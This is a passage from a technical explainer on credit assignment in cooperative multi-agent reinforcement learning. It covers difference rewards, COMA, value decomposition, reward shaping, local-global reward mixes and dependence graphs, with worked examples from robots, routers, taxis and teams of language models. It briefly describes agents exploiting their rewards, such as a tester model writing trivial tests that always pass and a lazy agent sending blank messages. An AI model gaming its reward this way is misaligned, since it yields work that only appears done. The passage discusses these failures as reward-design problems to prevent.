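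The proof of alignment fails if the other agents react to what the agent does. Suppose two followers always copy a leader's choice of night. All three agents together are worth 10 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, while the two followers alone would be worth 9 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. If the designer removes the leader from the record and leaves the followers where they were, the leader's difference reward is 10 − 9 = 1 for Monday and 4 − 0 = 4 for Tuesday. The leader therefore learns to choose Tuesday, which is worse for the team. The proof assumes that the leader's action doesn't affect the subtracted term, but here the term drops from 9 to 0 when the leader switches from Monday to Tuesday, because the followers switch too.

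Wolpert and colleagues built a worst case of this kind, with two followers for each leader. The agents began with a poor result and did worse as they learned. After 500 weeks, the program looked for agents whose choices were correlated, put them into groups of three, and gave each group a single difference reward that compared G with its value when the whole group was removed. The result quickly rose to the optimum. The same problem can arise in any task with many steps, because an agent's early actions affect the situations in which the others later act. A difference reward computed separately for each step can therefore be misaligned over the whole task.

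Difference rewards are also uninformative when no single agent can change the outcome. If two agents find the same fix, removing either one changes nothing, so both get 0, though the team would fail without both. Three agents that all vote for the right answer also get 0 if two votes are enough. The reward is usually 0 when every agent is needed, too, as in the all-or-nothing task from earlier, where 20 agents choose at random and all have to be right. One agent affects the outcome only if the other 19 are right, which happens about once in 524,000 trials. In the other trials, it learns no faster than it would from a global reward.

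### Learning the comparison instead

If there is no simulator, a neural network can estimate what would have happened. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, trains a central network to estimate Q(s, a), the team's expected return when the agents take joint action a in state s. It then gives agent i the credit

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a′, a₋ᵢ)),

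where the sum covers every action a′ that the agent could have taken, and πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) is the probability that its policy gives to a′ after the agent's history hᵢ. The comparison is with the agent's own average behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to pick a default action. Suppose four other robots are in bay A, and a robot tosses a coin and goes there too. The total is 47.5, the average over its two options is 47.25, and its credit is 0.25. If the coin had sent it to B, its credit would have been −0.25.

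Wolpert and Tumer had proposed the same comparison for one-step problems in 2001 and called it aristocrat utility. Deshmukh and colleagues report that, of all the terms that depend only on the other agents' actions, this one makes the reward easiest to learn from. In a task with many steps, Q already includes how the other agents will react later, which avoids the problem of the followers if the estimates are accurate. Accurate estimates become harder to get as the team grows. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10 billion joint actions, and training will cover very few of them.

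Value decomposition restricts Q, the estimated team value, to a combination of terms, one for each agent. VDN (value-decomposition networks) assumes that Q is the sum of these terms. QMIX lets a network combine them in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's term never lowers Q. In both cases, if each agent chooses the action that maximises its own term, the agents together maximise Q. Training uses only the global reward, so there is no need to compute each agent's credit separately.

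The restriction causes trouble when the value of an action depends heavily on what the other agents do. Suppose two agents earn 8 if both choose action 1, −12 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. Garrido-Merchán shows that neither VDN nor QMIX can represent these values when there are two actions. A sum fitted to all four combinations is off by 8 for every combination, but it still picks action 1 for both agents. If there is also a third action that works like the second, action 1 earns an average of −5.3 against a random partner, and the other two earn −4. A sum fitted to all nine combinations therefore favours the other two actions, and the team gets 0 instead of 8, even with more data of the same kind.

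Another technique, potential-based shaping, gives agents credit earlier. It adds a bonus

F = γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

whenever the state changes from s to s′. The designer chooses Ψ, a score for how promising a state is. (It has nothing to do with the potential function of a game.) For example, Ψ could be minus a robot's distance from its goal. If γ is 1, the robot then gains 3 for moving three metres closer and loses 3 for moving back, so it can't collect bonuses by going in circles. For a single agent, these bonuses never change which policies are best. Garrido-Merchán reports that Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to teams in 2011, where the bonuses leave the set of equilibria unchanged, although they can affect which one the agents reach.

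Shaping and difference rewards solve different problems, and *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin et al., 2014) combines them. A difference reward separates one agent's effect from the others', but it doesn't help when an action's benefit comes later. In the divided kitchen from the previous section, a one-step difference reward for passing an onion over the counter is 0. Shaping gives the supplier an immediate bonus if Ψ counts the onions within the cook's reach, but the designer has to know that onions there are useful.

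### Credit in language-model teams

These comparisons take a lot of computation in teams of language models, because each agent may write thousands of words and the team may only learn at the end whether its answer was right. Two methods from 2026 address this differently.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for assigning credit when a planner sends subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. The planner and workers all run on the same 8-billion-parameter model. After each attempt, SHARP hides one worker's contribution, produces a new answer without it, and checks whether that answer is right. In one example, a worker looked up a historical percentage and reported 92%. Without the worker, the planner relied on memory and wrongly answered 85%, so the worker's credit was 1. A worker whose contribution turned a right answer into a wrong one would get −1.

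SHARP's credit is a difference reward, although its name refers to Shapley values, because it compares the full team only with the team missing one member. That is probably an advantage, given what happens at the loading bays. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits. Each agent's final reward is 0.9 times the team's result, plus 0.9 times the agent's own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for using tools correctly.

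Over four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, the best method that gave all agents the same result, and 27.9% for a single trained agent. The paper's headline improvement of 14% over multi-agent methods is relative to the average of four of them, one of which had no training. Compared with MATPO alone, the improvement is about 6%. The largest gain over MATPO was on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning and the only benchmark used in training:

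| Who received individual credit | Score on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.0% |
| Planner only | 47.6% |
| Workers only | 48.0% |
| Planner and workers | 50.8% |

The MuSiQue test had only 200 questions, so the gap between the top and bottom rows is seven or eight questions. Computing credit for every worker nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, and the researchers don't report how well the method without individual credit would have done with twice as many batches. But the trained team needed about 9% less text per question, which would save money for as long as the system was in use.

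Most workers made no difference to the answer. Even after training with SHARP, 13% had positive credit, 4.4% had negative credit, and more than 80% had none. Some of the workers with no credit probably did nothing useful. Others may have duplicated another worker's finding, or done good work in an attempt that failed for a different reason. Credit alone can't distinguish these cases.

The other method, COSAC, comes from Deshmukh and colleagues and avoids repeated attempts. It is for agents that act in a fixed order, each seeing what the earlier ones wrote:

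1. The team attempts a task several times, and COSAC sorts each agent's output into a few categories, such as which answer it chose.
2. A linear regression estimates how much each agent's choice adds to the team's reward.
3. For each agent, COSAC keeps the earlier agents' outputs fixed and uses the current models to generate what this agent might have written instead and how the later agents would have responded.
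4. The agent's credit is the reward that the regression predicts after its actual choice, minus the average prediction over its alternatives.

Steps 3 and 4 apply COMA's comparison to agents that take turns. They also include the reactions of later agents, which a simple difference reward would miss. COSAC must generate extra text, but it needs no additional tests or graded answers.

Deshmukh and colleagues compared COSAC with flat credit, where every agent learns from the team's reward:

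| Task | Measure | Flat credit | COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated choices, 2 agents | Shortfall during training (lower is better) | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| Simulated choices, 4 agents | Shortfall during training | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| Simulated choices, 10 agents | Shortfall during training | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| Science questions, reward for agreeing on the right answer | Final reward | 0.838 | 0.910 |
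| Science questions, reward for individual correctness | Final reward | 0.922 | 0.903 |
| Programming | Average reward during training | 0.867 | 0.948 |

In the simulated tasks, COSAC helped more as the team grew, in line with the earlier analysis of noise. The evidence from language models is weaker. The science experiment used ten questions and four very small models, and the programming experiment used ten tasks, with one model each for planning, writing, reviewing and finishing the code. One programming task accounted for 81% of the gain. Without it, COSAC did better on four tasks, worse on four and the same on one or two. In 22 of the 30 programming runs, both methods ended with the same reward, so COSAC mostly helped the team reach that reward sooner.

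COSAC also depends on the regression having the right form. Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on a game in which two agents choose numbers and score 1 if both are even or both are odd, and −1 otherwise. Neither agent's number is good or bad by itself, so a regression with a separate term for each agent can't explain the reward. With such a regression, COSAC's shortfall was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 for flat credit. When the researchers added a term for each pair of choices, COSAC's shortfall fell to 0.084.

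Flat credit may still be good enough for language-model teams. It needs no replays or regression, it can't be misaligned, and Zarov and colleagues used it to train organisations of up to nine agents. It seems the sensible starting point for teams of two to four models, and a developer who can afford to double the cost of training should first check whether more training with flat credit gives the same improvement. The case for individual credit is stronger when one agent has become lazy. Whenever its partner succeeds, an agent that sends blank messages gets full reinforcement from flat credit, but its difference reward is 0. The case is also stronger in larger teams, though neither SHARP nor COSAC has been tested with ten or more language models learning together.

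## Combining local and global rewards

Flat credit and difference rewards are both calculated from the whole team's result. Many systems already produce local rewards too, such as a taxi's fares or a robot's deliveries. These are easy to learn from but can make agents compete, so designers have looked for ways to use them without letting them determine the outcome. A designer can mix local and global rewards in fixed proportions, move from one to the other during training, or give each agent only the rewards of the agents it can affect.

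### Fixed weights

The simplest combination is

(1 − w) × local reward + w × global reward,

where the mixing weight w lies between 0 and 1. If G is the sum of the local rewards, the weight has a simple meaning. Suppose an action changes the agent's own reward by x and the other agents' rewards by a total of y. G then changes by x + y, and the mixed reward changes by

(1 − w)x + w(x + y) = x + wy.

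The mixed reward therefore counts the agent's own result in full, plus a share w of its effect on the others.

At the loading bays, a robot that joins j others in bay A gains 8.5 − j and lowers their rewards by j in total, so its mixed reward changes by 8.5 − (1 + w)j. Robots keep moving into A as long as this is positive. They stop at the smallest whole number k that is not below 8.5/(1 + w):

| Weight w | 8.5/(1 + w) | Robots in A | G | G if the global part is an average |
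|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 9 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 7 | 42.5 | 29.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.67 | 6 | 46 | 37 |
| 0.75 | 4.86 | 5 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |

A weight of 0.75 works as well as a fully global reward here. Any weight above 0.7 makes it unattractive for a sixth robot to join A, because that robot gains 3.5 while the others lose a total of 5, and 3.5/5 = 0.7.

The last column uses the robots' average earnings as the global part instead of their total. This makes the global part ten times smaller, so the weight has to exceed 0.96 to reach the optimum. A weight from a published paper is therefore useful only to a designer who scales both rewards as in the paper.

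The right weight also depends on the task. In the earlier example, where sending a message costs the sender 1 and gives the other agent 3, any weight above 1/3 makes sending worthwhile for the sender. Below 1/3, raising the weight doesn't change what the agents should do. Such thresholds may explain why Tampuu and colleagues saw such a sudden change in Pong between a half-global reward and a three-quarters-global one.

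A lower weight also reduces noise. In the example where the global reward counts right actions, an agent needs about 2(n − 1)w² trials of each action to detect its own effect. With 101 agents, this is 200 trials at w = 1 and 50 at w = 0.5. The number still grows in proportion to team size. To keep it constant, the designer would have to lower the weight as agents join, and eventually the agents would start to compete again. A mix of the global reward and a difference reward avoids this danger because both rewards are aligned with G.

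### Packet routers and language-model roles

Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, trained simulated internet routers to split traffic among several paths. The routers had to keep the utilisation of the network's busiest link as low as possible, to leave room for bursts of traffic. The global reward was 1 minus that utilisation. One local reward applied the same formula to the links attached to the router, and another applied it to all the links that the router's traffic could reach. The mixed rewards added the global reward and a local one with equal weight. In another version, the local reward's weight decreased during training.

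The table gives the share of ten training runs that converged in each of three networks:

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Local, attached links | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Local, reachable links | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Global + attached links | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Global + reachable links | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Global + attached links, fading | 70% | 70% | 60% |
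| Global + reachable links, fading | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In all three networks, training converged more often with each mixed reward than with either of its components alone, although some of these differences amount to a single run. The local reward for attached links did not cover links with no learning router attached. In most of the failed runs that Mao and colleagues inspected, the most or least used link was one of these.

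Convergence did not guarantee the best result. In the moderate network, the local reward for reachable links gave a peak utilisation of 0.62 alone and 0.68 when mixed with the global reward. Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and recommend the fixed mix over the fading one because it needs less tuning. Their learning method reuses stored experience, and as the weight changes in the fading mix, the stored rewards no longer match the current formula.

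In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a similar sum for teams of language models. Each agent's reward is α times a team reward, plus a reward for its own role. The paper sets α to 1 without tuning it. In a team of a coder and a tester, the team reward is the share of the dataset's own tests that the program passes. The coder's role reward is 0.8 times that share, plus 0.1 for code that compiles and 0.1 for code that runs without crashing. The tester's role reward depends on whether a correct reference program passes the tests it wrote.

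The coder's two rewards can hardly conflict, but the tester's could, because the reference program also passes trivial tests that would never catch a bug. Presumably to prevent this, the detailed formula refers to mutation testing, which checks whether tests detect planted bugs.

Zhao and colleagues also reduce noise by having an agent write four alternative outputs from the same history at every turn. Training compares only these four with one another. Since all four follow the same earlier work by teammates, that work adds no noise to the comparison. The team then continues with the highest-scoring output.

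Training raised the team's score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 28.0% to 33.1% with 8-billion-parameter models. On a route-planning task, two smaller models that trained together reached 96%. Models that trained separately and were then combined reached 16%, so good feedback on each agent's own part was not enough. Zhao and colleagues do not compare different values of α, however, so it is unclear how much the mix itself contributed.

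Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *MAS-OPD* that role rewards also take work to maintain, because designers have to rewrite them whenever the task format, the roles or the rules of interaction change. Their method needs no role rewards because a larger teacher model scores every token the agents write. Pairs of 4-billion-parameter models trained this way scored 32.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 28.2% for the best pairs trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison is not quite even, because only the first group had a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

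### Starting local and ending global

With a fixed mix, some misalignment can remain throughout training. A schedule avoids this by raising w to 1. The local part gives clear feedback early on, when teammates' random actions make the global reward noisiest, and the global part determines the policies the agents end up with. At the loading bays, the robots would crowd into A at first and then leave one by one as w rose, with the last surplus robot leaving at w = 0.7.

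OpenAI combined local and global rewards to train OpenAI Five, the five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. A parameter called "team spirit" set how much of each agent's reward came from the team's average instead of its own reward, and OpenAI raised it during training.

The local phase can have lasting effects, though. By the time the weight rises, agents may have stopped exploring or settled at an equilibrium that is poor for the team but stable under the global reward. In the earlier game with two equilibria, a local reward that favoured the first action would bring both agents to the worse one, and they would stay there after the switch to a global reward.

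### Dispatching taxis in Manhattan

*Global Rewards in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (Hoppe, Enders et al., 2023) compares a schedule against local rewards, global rewards and a fixed mix of the two. It simulates a company with a fleet of driverless taxis, using records of real trips in New York. Every minute, the company assigns each new ride request to a vehicle or rejects it. The objective is to maximize the fleet's total profit, fares minus driving costs.

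Each possible vehicle-request pairing is an agent, which either accepts or declines the ride. All agents share one network. A matching step then picks the best set of accepted pairings, with at most one vehicle per request and one new request per vehicle. Under the local reward, an agent receives the profit from its own ride, so it can earn a good reward for a ride to a district full of idle taxis even though that ride leaves the fleet badly spread.

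The scheduled algorithm works as follows:

1. One pair of critics, which are networks that estimate future reward, learns from local rewards. Another pair learns from the fleet's total profit. Each pair uses the lower of its two estimates, to avoid overoptimism.
2. The local critics give a loss that favours actions with a high local reward. The global critics give a loss that favours actions with a high total profit, with the other agents' actions fixed.
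3. The policy learns from (1 − κ) times the local loss plus κ times the global loss.
4. The weight κ rises from 0 to 1 during training.

The schedule therefore blends two losses instead of two rewards, so neither pair of critics has to learn a target that shifts with the weight, which was the problem with Mao and colleagues' fading rewards. The global critics can also learn from the start, using experience from a policy that the local loss keeps reasonably competent.

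The local phase can be very short. Most of the best schedules set κ to the elapsed fraction of training raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.5. With a power of 0.5, κ is 0.1 after 1% of training and 0.5 after 25%, while with a power of 0.01 it is 0.95 after 1%. Larger fleets needed larger powers, which lengthen the local phase.

Hoppe and colleagues also wanted to use COMA's comparison with an agent's average behaviour. But their learning method, soft actor-critic, already averages over the agent's two options, weighted by the policy's probabilities. They prove that subtracting COMA's average then cancels the estimated profit, leaving only a term that encourages random behaviour. They instead subtract a different average, which weights both options equally at first and later takes its weights from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

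This change may do less than claimed. In the formula as printed, the new average doesn't depend on the current policy's parameters, so it adds a constant to the loss and leaves the gradient unchanged. The useful information about each agent's effect seems to come from the global critics, which the plain global method also has. That would explain why both methods had the same trouble when the fleet grew.

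The table gives the scheduled method's average gain in profit over the local one:

| Zones | Vehicles | Gain over local rewards | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 11 | 6 | −0.2% | 0.52 |
| 11 | 18 | 0.2% | 0.22 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.9% | below 0.01 |
| 38 | 100 | 0.6% | below 0.01 |

Two of the five differences could easily be due to chance. The gain was largest with 24 vehicles in 11 zones, where supply and demand were roughly in balance. With six vehicles the taxis were rarely idle, and with 15 vehicles in the smallest area a taxi was usually available for every request, so better decisions could improve results less. Hoppe and colleagues consider even a 1% gain valuable to an operator. A simple rule that accepted every profitable request in order of arrival earned 2.4% to 3.5% less than the scheduled method.

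The purely global methods learned reliably only in the two smallest cases. With 18 and 24 vehicles, they failed in a third of training runs and otherwise needed about ten times as many steps as the local method. With 100 vehicles, neither they nor the fixed mix converged. The scheduled method converged every time, in at most about twice as many steps as the local one, so it let the team learn from the global reward even with 100 vehicles.

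With 24 vehicles, the reward also changed which profitable requests the company turned down:

| | Local | Global | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profitable requests rejected | 17.6% | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| Rejected if the destination had no taxis | 16.4% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| Rejected if it had more than two taxis | 20.2% | 19.3% | 18.5% |

The global column uses the version with the adjusted average. All three methods were less likely to send a taxi to a well-supplied zone than to an empty one. The gap was 3.8 percentage points with local rewards, 6.4 with global rewards and 4.9 with the schedule. This fits the objective, since a taxi helps the fleet more where there are few others.

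The schedule also had a drawback. Hoppe and colleagues measured the ratio of the profits available in a zone after the company rejected a ride there to those available after it accepted one. A high ratio means that the company was holding taxis back for more profitable rides. The ratio was 1.87 with global rewards and 1.75 with local ones, but only 1.27 with the schedule. They suspect that mixing the two rewards made future demand harder to anticipate.

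### Only the rewards an action can reach

A mixing weight is the same for all teammates, including those an agent could not have affected. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, by Le and Ta, instead presents a method that selects, for each action, which of the other agents' later rewards to include.

They start with a graph in which an arrow runs from agent j to agent i whenever j's current state or action can influence i's next state. The arrows can change from step to step, for example as robots approach one another. The meeting time from j to i is the number of steps before anything j does now could affect i, directly or through other agents. It is 0 from an agent to itself and infinite if there is no path.

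Suppose that robot 1 can affect robot 2 at the next step, robot 2 can then affect robot 3, and robot 4 works in another building. Each earns 1 at every step for five steps. To judge robot 1's first action:

1. Add all of robot 1's own rewards, for a total of 5.
2. Skip robot 2's reward at the current step, since the action can't have affected it yet, and add the other 4.
3. Skip robot 3's first two rewards and add the other 3.
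4. Leave out robot 4.

The pruned sum is 12, while the global return is 20. Training uses the pruned sum in place of the global return. If rewards are discounted, each reward keeps its usual discount.

The skipped rewards would have been the same on average whatever robot 1 did, so they add only noise. Le and Ta prove that leaving them out doesn't change the expected gradient. Agents therefore still learn to maximise G, whereas a mix with a low weight would teach them to maximise something else. The pruned sum is the local return if no agent affects any other, and essentially the global return if every agent affects every other. The method would therefore not help at the loading bays.

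How much the pruning helps depends on the meeting times. For each ordered pair of agents, Le and Ta take the worst-case expected value of γ raised to the meeting time. With γ = 0.9, this is 1 for an agent and itself, 0.9 for an agent and one it affects at the next step, and 0 for an agent and one it never affects. The sum over all pairs, Γ, lies between N and N² for a team of N agents. The bound on the number of samples is smaller than the ordinary policy gradient's by a factor of N²/Γ.

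For example, if 100 agents work in separate groups of five, and each agent directly affects the other four in its group, Γ is 100 × (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 460, and the bound is about 22 times smaller. The bound is 100 times smaller if no agent affects another, and almost unchanged if they all affect one another immediately. These are upper bounds, so the actual saving may differ. They guarantee convergence only to a point where the gradient is close to zero. With a further assumption, this point is an approximate equilibrium, but it may not be the best joint policy.

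Designers rarely know the exact graph, so Le and Ta estimate it with two networks. The first predicts agent j's action from j's state alone, and the second also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If this extra information reduces the uncertainty about j's action by more than about 10%, they draw an arrow from j to i, because j's action has apparently affected i's state. In case they miss an arrow, they reduce the weight of rewards from unconnected agents instead of removing those rewards.

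On six versions of level-based foraging, the scores were:

| Learning algorithm | Local reward | Global reward | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Multi-agent PPO, with a shared critic | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

A simple rule that connected each agent to at most two others within two squares did about as well as the learned graph, so a designer who understands the system may not need to learn the graph. In a second test, Le and Ta gave the algorithm the correct graph, and its lead over the global reward widened as the team grew.

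The learned graph did not improve results on SMAClite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark. Le and Ta give two limitations that may be relevant. The method assumes that an agent's own state is enough to tell which other agents can affect it, which fails when another agent suddenly comes into view. It also detects only traces of actions, so it can miss agents that matter because of where they are. An example might be a unit that blocks a passage by standing still.

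### Earlier ways of sharing with neighbours

*Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2021) had already combined local rewards with value decomposition. Its method, LOMAQ, assumes a known, fixed graph and learns a separate value for each agent or group from that group's own rewards. In two tests with 15 agents, independent learners with local rewards improved quickly but settled on a worse solution than LOMAQ's.

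LOMAQ requires that raising one agent's utility never lowers any group's value. If each agent forms its own group, the method can't represent the loading bay example, where a robot that moves into A can raise its own value while lowering the others'. Larger groups relax the restriction but give less specific feedback.

If only a global reward is available, LOMAQ can estimate each agent's share by fitting one term per agent. These estimates can be wrong when the agents' results overlap. When two agents covered the same landmark, the global reward was 1, but the fitted terms added up to 2. Zohar and colleagues corrected this by adding a term for the pair.

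Agents can also decide for themselves how much reward to share. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent one policy for acting and another for dividing its reward between itself and its neighbours. The shares add up to 1, so sharing doesn't itself change the team's total. The acting policy learns to maximise the agent's own reward after sharing, and the sharing policy learns to maximise the team's total.

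When agents share rewards, they also share losses. In one test, agents could eat food for 1 point or attack each other, which gave the attacker 2 points and took 4 from the victim. If the victim passed half of its reward to the attacker, it would also pass on half of its loss, and the attacker would gain nothing. With 20 agents, learned sharing yielded 0.86 per step, compared with 0.71 for fixed shares and 0.66 for no sharing. With 50 agents, learned sharing yielded 0.91, while fixed shares yielded 0.79, which was worse than the 0.86 for no sharing.

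Yi and colleagues also trained traffic lights at 36 junctions. Vehicles waited at 0.58 red lights per junction with learned sharing and about 0.8 with the other two methods. Unlike a single fixed weight, learned sharing could change over time, and most lights kept a smaller share of their reward during the two rush periods, when a queue at one junction was more likely to affect the next.

Adding a neighbour's reward to an agent's own also adds noise from the neighbour's actions. *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this noise by using the best reward that each neighbour could still get after the agent's move. Suppose a robot can reach its goal equally well by going up or right, but going up blocks another robot's best route. Going right then earns more, whether or not the other robot takes that route.

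Song and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, agents make jointly optimal choices when both parts of the reward have equal weight. However, the weight they found by searching for the neighbours' part was only 0.1675. In the most crowded maps, with 64 and 128 robots, the new reward increased the success rate by more than 20% without changing the learning algorithm or the network.

### Choosing a reward

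These results suggest a procedure based on the number of agents, whether the designer can trace results to them, how strongly they affect one another, and whether a simulator is available:

1. With up to about ten agents, try the global reward first. If the team learns well enough, stop here.
2. With more agents, or if learning stalls, check whether G divides into parts that belong to particular agents. If it doesn't, there is no local reward to mix in. Use a difference reward if there is a simulator, and a learned comparison such as COMA's if not.
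3. If G does divide, find out how far the effects of an action spread. With a simulator, use the replay test and record the changes in the agent's own reward (x) and in the others' rewards (y). Without one, use what is known about the system, such as a map.
4. Choose a reward from the table below, compare it with a simpler one on G, and repeat the replay test as the agents improve.

| An action affects | With a simulator | Without a simulator |
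|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody else | Local reward | Local reward, while watching G |
| A few identifiable agents | The pruned sum, with a graph based on replays | The pruned sum, with a graph based on a map or other knowledge |
| Most of the team | Difference reward | Schedule from local to global |

A fixed mix of local and global rewards is a reasonable shortcut when the replays show that a moderate weight on G is enough. When an action changes the agent's own reward and G in opposite directions, the weight must exceed the size of the change in the agent's reward divided by the size of the change in G. The weight therefore has to be above the largest such ratio in the sample. Raising it further never makes the mixed reward and G change in opposite directions. This method assumes that G is the sum of the local rewards. It also covers only the sampled states, so the designer should leave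 some margin.

If 500 traffic lights should minimise total waiting time, learning from a global reward could take about 1,000 trials of each action by the earlier formula. But every queue belongs to a junction, and a light mostly affects nearby junctions, so the pruned sum is a natural choice. If the lights can change every ten seconds and cars take a minute to reach the next junction, that junction's queue should count towards a light's reward from the sixth step after it acts. Good traffic simulators exist, so the designer can replay single changes to check whether effects travel further than expected. Rush hour should be tested separately, because a queue that backs up through several junctions connects lights that are independent at other times.

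By contrast, the global reward is the obvious starting point for a software team of four language models: a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. The only reliable result is whether the finished program passes a hidden set of tests, and nobody can tell how much the reviewer contributed to that result. Replays are also expensive. If the tester stops doing useful work, the designer could add a small reward for tests that accept a correct program and catch planted bugs, then shrink it to zero, as the Kimi Team did with its extra rewards. If the tester stops again once that reward is gone, it may be worth the expense to replay some runs without the tester and use the difference in the result as its credit.
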